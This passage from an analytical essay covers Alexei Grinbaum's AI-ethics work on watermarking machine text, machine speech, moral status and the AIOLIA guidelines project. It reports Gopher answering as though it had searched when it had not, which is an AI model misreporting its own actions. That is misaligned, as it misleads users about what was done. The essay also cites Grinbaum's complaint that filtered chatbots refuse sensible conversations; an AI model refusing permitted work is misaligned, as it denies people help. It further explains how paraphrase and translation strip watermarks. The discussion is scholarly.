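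TechEthos, a European project on the ethics of new technologies, helped fund both papers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also worked on the ethics of virtual reality, neurotechnology and climate engineering for the project. Grinbaum has also contributed to iRECS, a European project on research ethics, according to his biography on the CNPEN website.

### Why mark a machine's words

*The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022) explains in more detail why such text should be marked. Grinbaum and Adomaitis start from the claim that a language model does not understand what it writes, which other philosophers dispute. If so, nobody meant the words, yet readers supply both a meaning and a speaker. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the language model Gopher about the history of Prague Castle. The program offers to look it up, the user accepts, and it answers as though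 it had searched, although it had not.

The authors also point to ordinary cases in which origin matters. People trust a newspaper report partly because a journalist is accountable for it, and a teacher learns little about a student from an essay the student did not write.

The watermark is a weak remedy for projection. The authors say that people project feelings onto a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, so a hidden mark would not have helped the young Canadian. Responsibility is a much better argument for the watermark, because someone defamed by a text needs to know whether to look for an author or a manufacturer.

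### A code of letters

The idea for the proposed mark comes from the "Bible code". In 1994 three researchers read letters at equal distances from one another in the Hebrew text of Genesis and reported finding hidden details about famous rabbis. Critics soon found equally "significant" patterns in *War and Peace*. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that the Bible code doesn't exist, but suggest that a language model could put a real code of this kind into its output. The model might spell "GPT" with letters 256 places apart, or write an "o" at every 64th character.

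An invented sentence shows how it works with a step of five:

your **B**us is **O**n tha**T** side

The fifth, tenth and fifteenth letters, not counting spaces, spell "BOT". A real code would use a much wider interval between letters, so that the model could choose its words almost freely and the reader would not notice the code.

At intervals of 256 letters, the three letters of "GPT" span 513 letters, or about 110 English words, so a shorter reply cannot carry the mark. The same three letters will also appear at that spacing by chance roughly once in every 30,000 letters of ordinary English, so a checker would have to find several copies in a row before drawing any conclusion.

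### Putting the code to the test

The paper calls for a mark that resists deliberate editing and concludes that the letter code meets this requirement, but it reports no tests, and the invented sentence raises doubts. Replacing "bus" with "coach" makes every fifth letter spell "CIHD". In a longer text, such a change does less damage because the letters after it are still equally spaced, so a checker can find the code again from a new starting point. But ordinary copyediting easily adds or removes a letter every hundred words or so, which would break every copy of "GPT".

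Paraphrasing damages the code more, because different words change the letters and their positions. Translation replaces the whole text, sometimes with another alphabet, and removes the code completely.

Statistical watermarks withstand light editing better. A language model chooses at random among likely next words or parts of words, and its maker can bias those choices slightly, leaving a faint pattern across the text. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention a related scheme from 2011 whose statistical trace survives small edits. They object that only someone with the secret key or function can detect such marks, and they want one that any attentive reader could find.

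This is a good democratic reason, but it creates a dilemma. Publishing the word and the spacing would let anybody remove the mark or plant it in text a person wrote. But if the maker keeps them secret, readers will have to try many words and spacings, and they will eventually find a chance pattern, as the critics did in *War and Peace*.

Watermarks don't help when a model's maker refuses to use them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves note in the 2023 paper that individuals can now reproduce a capable model cheaply, and that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another. A propagandist will pick an unmarked model. Watermarks will mostly catch careless people and help honest ones, although the paper's most alarming examples involve large-scale disinformation.

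By 2023 both the authors and the committee had conceded that watermarks cannot be guaranteed to work. The CNPEN adds that a mark should be hard to erase yet readable by common software, whichever company's model produced the text, and leaves the problem of balancing these requirements to future research. Both still call watermarks a necessary regulatory step. That position is defensible as long as people treat a mark as evidence that a machine wrote the text and never count a missing mark as evidence of a human author.

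### Watermarks in 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required providers operating in the European Union to make their models' output detectable as machine-made, as Puel (2026) reports in *Pouvons-nous encore marquer les machines ?*, an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic then announced that it would put an invisible watermark in the text its Claude models produce. The CNPEN had recommended something similar three years earlier, though the idea had other advocates. Aaronson, whom OpenAI had recruited, devised a watermark for language models before ChatGPT existed.

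The new law imposes this duty while the technical argument continues. Puel lists questions that the law has revived, including whether a watermark makes answers worse, how well it withstands tools designed to erase it, and whether it mainly serves the laboratories, which want to keep machine text out of their own training data. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had mentioned that motive in 2022 as a technical reason for marking, alongside their ethical one.

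Grinbaum now works on watermarks for education in a project called OpenLLM, according to the programme of PASC26, a scientific computing conference (*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, 2026). His interest goes back at least to Opinion No. 7, in which the committee asked public authorities to give teachers and students a program, similar to a plagiarism checker, for telling machine-written essays from human ones. Education is a promising place to try watermarks because a school can choose which model its pupils use in class, though it has much less say over the one they use at home.

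## Speaking machines and their moral standing, 2023 to 2026

Grinbaum argues in his 2023 book *Parole de machines* ("The speech of machines"), published the year after ChatGPT came out, that it matters who is speaking. A rule that machines must mark their text makes sense only if this is true. In September 2023 he wrote about the subject in the Catholic review *Études*, in an article that Cairn.info lists as "Talking to machines".

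Grinbaum starts from the premise that, until recently, anyone who came across a sentence could assume a human had composed it. Language models have ended this, so humans are no longer the only source of the speech used in their public debates.

### From words to numbers and back

A language model first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number from a fixed list. The numbers are arbitrary labels. Grinbaum's April 2025 slides, *L'IA generative et la science … avec un peu d'éthique*, show a passage in this form. It decodes to the beginning of a summary of the European Union's 2019 guidelines on AI ethics, in which "Trustworthy AI" appears twice as 17236, 43629, 15592.

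Each label points to a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these lists until tokens that people use in similar ways have similar lists. The model combines the lists for all the text so far and scores every possible next token. It then turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose three candidates score 2, 1 and 0. The usual formula divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides that by the total for all candidates. At a temperature of 1, the three get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the top candidate rises to about 87%, and near zero it is chosen almost every time.

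Grinbaum considers this element of chance important. Without it, a chatbot would always answer the same question in the same way and bore its users, and with too much it would talk nonsense. He thinks an amount in between gives the best imitation of human free will. This counts against his earlier proposal that machines draw lots to stay out of human conflicts. If chance makes a machine look more like a person with a will, it is an odd way to persuade people that nobody is there to blame. He could answer that people who know a machine drew lots have less reason to imagine a will behind the result.

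### The number became word

Grinbaum has lectured at least twice under the title *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe* ("And the number became word"), which reworks the line in the Gospel of John where the Word becomes flesh. He spoke at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris in November 2023, with the subtitle *La parole des machines*, and at the École normale supérieure in December 2025. The abstract for the 2025 lecture raises the questions of whether people should trust AI systems and whether speaking machines are changing the human condition.

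The title is a motif in Grinbaum's sense. Something foreign to human life enters it in a form that people can meet and answer. The comparison fails on where the speech comes from. In the Gospel, the Word is with God from the beginning and has a meaning before anyone hears it, whereas in his account the machine's sentences gain meaning only when a user reads them.

Grinbaum ends the 2025 slides with a dialogue by Heidegger, under the heading "Responsibility and merit". A teacher and a scientist discuss a mysterious region where there is nothing to be responsible for, because it is the region of speech, which answers only to itself. This describes a chatbot's output well, but it is risky for Grinbaum because Heidegger's characters are talking about speech in general. If speech never answers to anyone, human speakers are no more responsible for their words than machines are, and Grinbaum loses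 the distinction he wants to draw between them.

In the book, Grinbaum goes further. He cites Hannah Arendt's claim that whatever people do, know or experience makes sense only to the extent that they can speak about it, and declares this condition obsolete. That seems too hasty, because Arendt was describing what people need to make sense of their lives, and a chatbot does not take that away. He needs only the weaker claim that a fluent sentence is no longer evidence of a person with something at stake in it.

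### What machine speech does to people

Grinbaum worries mainly that people who talk to machines begin, without noticing, to talk like them, and then talk that way to each other. Across millions of users, this imitation slowly changes the norms of a language.

Linguists have begun to test whether chatbots change how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks after its release. This supports Grinbaum on vocabulary, but it is far from confirming his larger fear that the language of machines is covering human joys and sorrows like the water over the temples of Alexandria, and that poetry is giving way to "the new speakers from California".

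He also thinks that the citizen is turning into the user. The Enlightenment imagined the citizen as a rational, informed defender of liberties, whereas a user adores useful functions and is by turns affectionate, annoyed and bored. Because the same person is both, it is hard to say when the change happens or how to measure it.

Grinbaum also worries about the filters that companies add to chatbots. He accepts that their overall effect is good, since a model that doesn't understand what words mean will otherwise produce insults and dangerous advice. But filtered chatbots also refuse sensible conversations, including some that would help or comfort the user, and they write dull, sterile prose that people may start to copy. He says that fear of harm itself becomes a source of evil once designers treat it as absolute, and he characteristically traces that evil to the designers.

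He does welcome some of what the machines can do. He calls their inventiveness extraordinary and notes that nobody explicitly programmed it. One of his 2025 slides is headed "'Ethical problems' are 'AI for science' features", presumably because made-up output can help someone looking for hypotheses. Another, headed "Emergent trickery", is harder to reconcile with his view that machines have no intentions, unless he means only to describe their behaviour.

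### Pauses, laws and catastrophes

In March 2023 an open letter signed by thousands of people asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Grinbaum has little hope of slowing machines down to a speed that people can follow. He says that the demand sounds fine in ordinary language but does not fit how machines work, because their inhuman speed is what makes them useful. This argument works better against slowing computers down than against pausing training, which would give people time without slowing any existing chatbot.

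He is also pessimistic about politicians, who in his view know too little mathematics and computing to govern code. He thinks nobody can stop the change or take ChatGPT away from its millions of users, so the only realistic option is to alter the design. He wants the design to become "less hasty", which is at least related to what the letter asked for.

Grinbaum wants machine text to carry a distinguishing mark, but he warns that too much law could remove the point of using a chatbot. Someone ordering a pizza does not care whether the words come from an employee or a program and should not have to sit through warnings, but a teacher marking an essay cares very much. This position is slightly less strict than the disclosure rule he helped the CNPEN write in 2021.

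Grinbaum writes in *Parole de machines* that intelligent machines calculate and optimise mathematical functions, and do not aim to erase civilisation or human beings. He says this optimisation has unforeseen effects on people, above all a simplification of human life that was already under way. But most people who fear a catastrophe do not think that machines will set out to cause one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, worries about the unforeseen effects of a machine that competently optimises the wrong function. Grinbaum describes the same mechanism but expects a cultural loss from it, and he would need a further argument to show that the damage would go no further.

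### Do the words mean anything to the machine?

Grinbaum calls a machine's speech "asemantic", meaning that it has no meaning for the machine. He writes that the associations inside the calculation are numerical correlations, not logical or conceptual reasoning. But he rejects the idea that a language model is a parrot, because it builds new sentences instead of copying old ones. His earlier work on robots dealt mostly with imitation. By 2023 he considers machines much more capable, though he does not think they understand any more than before.

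The philosopher Thibaut Giraud starts his *La Parole aux machines* (2025) from almost the same sentence as Grinbaum, that we have lost the monopoly on language, but reaches a different conclusion. *Robots parleurs*, Anselin's May 2026 review of the book, sets out the evidence. Researchers trained a model on chess games written in standard notation, which gave it only lists of moves and never a board. They found artificial neurons in the model whose activity depended on whether a certain piece stood on a certain square. When they changed those values, the model played as if the piece were gone.

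So the model had built something that works like a board. The experiment also shows why "only correlations" is a weak objection. The internal values correlate with the position of the pieces, but changing them also changes the play as a missing piece would. Neuroscientists identify representations in a brain similarly, by finding neurons that are regularly active when someone sees or thinks of an object.

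The traditional reply is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a box and follows a rule book so well that the people outside think the box understands them. Giraud answers that the man is only one part of the mechanism, and that the whole room may understand. Searle's argument therefore fails as a proof, though Giraud's answer does not show that any actual room understands anything.

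A defender of Grinbaum can draw on better arguments than Searle's. Chess is an unusually favorable example because a list of moves completely determines the position. But a model that has encountered pain or Prague only in text may represent in detail how people talk about them without having any contact with either. Anselin regrets that Giraud does not discuss the philosopher Michel Bitbol, who thinks that cognition depends on being a living body. He also cites Éloïse Boisseau's warning about a "metonymical trap", in which people credit the machine with intelligence that lies in what they do with its output.

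Giraud objects that defenders of human uniqueness say a machine will never manage a particular task, then retreat to some difference they cannot put into words once it does. This is a fair complaint against people who made such predictions, but Bitbol's claim is about bodies, and a machine passing another test would not refute it.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, object on different grounds, questioning whether debates about these programs should rely on a distinction between appearance and reality at all. Grinbaum is closer to them than he may seem. He says that the "digital individual" behind a text is an illusion, but that if its effect on the user is real, then the digital individual is also real for that user, in the mode of "as if". What goes on inside the machine therefore matters less to his ethics than the text's effect on the reader.

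The evidence on internal representations makes it hard to maintain that a model only manipulates meaningless signs, but it has less bearing on whether anyone can hold the model responsible for what it says. A five-year-old understands most of what she says, yet no court would enforce a contract she had signed. Grinbaum could therefore grant that a machine understands a good deal and still deny that it is responsible. But he contrasts a "responsible agent" who can answer for what he says with the "asemantic" speech of a machine. This makes his better-supported claim, that the machine is not responsible, look as if it depends on the claim that its speech has no meaning.

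### Agent and patient

Grinbaum's position on moral agency has hardened since the 2015 article, which discussed engineering virtues into devices. He now says that people cannot attribute any responsibility to an AI system.

In 2015, Grinbaum wanted an "intermediate" moral status for modern devices. That is difficult to combine with his later view that the digital individual is an illusion, since an illusion has no interests to respect. But his premises in *Parole de machines* are about language, and moral status depends on something else, most obviously on whether a being can suffer. A fish has no language but may suffer. A program could write beautifully about pain without feeling any, or could conceivably feel something that doesn't show in what it writes.

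Consciousness therefore matters more to moral status than grammar does. In July 2026 the CEA, Grinbaum's employer, published *Les grands modèles de langage ont-ils une conscience ?*, an interview with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. The occasion was a study in which the American company Anthropic reported finding a space inside its model Claude where the model "reflects" on ideas without necessarily putting them into words.

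Dehaene is known for the theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In a 2017 article in *Science*, he, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that the machines of the time mostly did the kind of processing that is unconscious in people. Their test concerns what a system does with information, so it does not rule out a machine for being made of silicon. On such a theory, a space of unspoken ideas would be significant if many of the model's other processes could draw on it, and much less so if it were just one more stage in the calculation. Bitbol would reject the test itself. Being conscious would not automatically make Claude a moral agent.

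### AIOLIA

Grinbaum coordinates AIOLIA, a European project whose task is roughly to tell the people who build and use machines what is expected of them. Such guidance is needed if machines cannot answer for what they do. The project runs from 1 February 2025 to 31 January 2028 with a budget of €2,999,895, funded entirely by the European Union, according to ERCIM's *AIOLIA*. The CEA leads it, with 19 partners from Europe, Canada, China, Japan and South Korea.

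According to the PASC26 programme, more than 200 documents offer guidance on AI values and principles. An engineer may still not know what "transparency" requires of a particular product. Digital Watch's *AIOLIA framework translates AI principles into system design* reports Grinbaum's view that the meaning of a principle varies so much with context that people need concrete examples. The AIOLIA project therefore works from real uses of AI up to the principles, an approach that CORDIS's *Actionable guidelines for AI ethics*, the official EU record, calls "bottom-up". The project will also produce training materials, including podcasts, TikTok videos and a chatbot that teaches AI ethics, although Grinbaum worries about people learning to speak from chatbots.

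The first large result is *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026). Grinbaum did not co-write it, although the CEA reviewed it. It covers six European cases, which CORDIS's *Practical ethics for the AI age* describes along with four from outside Europe. The cases include doctors making diagnoses, recruiters hiring workers, and "deepfake therapy" for grief and trauma, which is close to the deadbots that had troubled the CNPEN.

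One case concerns safety engineers who use AI to speed up the approval of software releases. The method has four steps:

1. The partners choose the principles that matter for the system. Here they chose robustness and reliability, human oversight, and the avoidance of over-reliance and deskilling.
2. They break each principle into components. Auditability came under robustness, and accuracy under human oversight.
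3. They write practical measures for each component, some technical and some organisational. Measures that recur across the cases include logs, named people with oversight duties, continuous checks on performance, staff training and human validation of high-impact decisions.
4. They review the result for gaps. The partners received a first draft in November 2025 and were still correcting it in late February 2026.

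For software releases, such measures would let an engineer look up what the system did and require her to approve important ones herself. The partners in this case saw a danger that she would become a "passive validator" who signs whatever the system proposes. In the longer run, her employer may replace her with someone cheaper who lacks the expertise to notice a subtle error.

Across the six cases, Bayerl and colleagues collected 175 measures, 101 of them technical. Human oversight, a principle drawn from this case, is the only one for which they found no organisational measures. That is worrying, because keeping a log does not ensure that anyone reads it, and a company's decision to do without its specialists is clearly an organisational problem. The separate principle on deskilling does have organisational measures, so the gap may partly reflect how the measures were classified. Bayerl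 and colleagues, who use "A tidy principle-based framework is an illusion" as a heading, admit that their classification is loose.

The medical case is harder for Grinbaum, who wants responsibility to stay with human beings. The partners in that case found that it tends to go to the wrong people. Either so many share it that nobody is clearly responsible, or it falls on individual doctors working with "systems they did not design".

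The project also departs somewhat from its coordinator's early work. Grinbaum first turned to stories because he thought the usual rational tools left out moral questions. Bayerl and colleagues found that their industrial partners talked more easily about risk than about ethics, and they recommend starting from risk. This is a sensible way to involve engineers, but it brings back the vocabulary that the golem story was supposed to supplement.

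Whether the guidance works is still an open question. Bayerl and colleagues observe that their cases raised much the same concerns as ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI, but this overlap is weaker evidence because they cite ALTAI as the source of the principle in their worked example. The partners who helped to write the measures also validated them. Bayerl and colleagues say that measures for early-stage systems rest on anticipated risks rather than experience of real use, and should be labelled as preliminary.

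Better evidence would not be hard to collect in the safety engineers' case. Researchers could plant known faults in a series of software releases, give the measures to half the teams, and count how many faults each half lets through.
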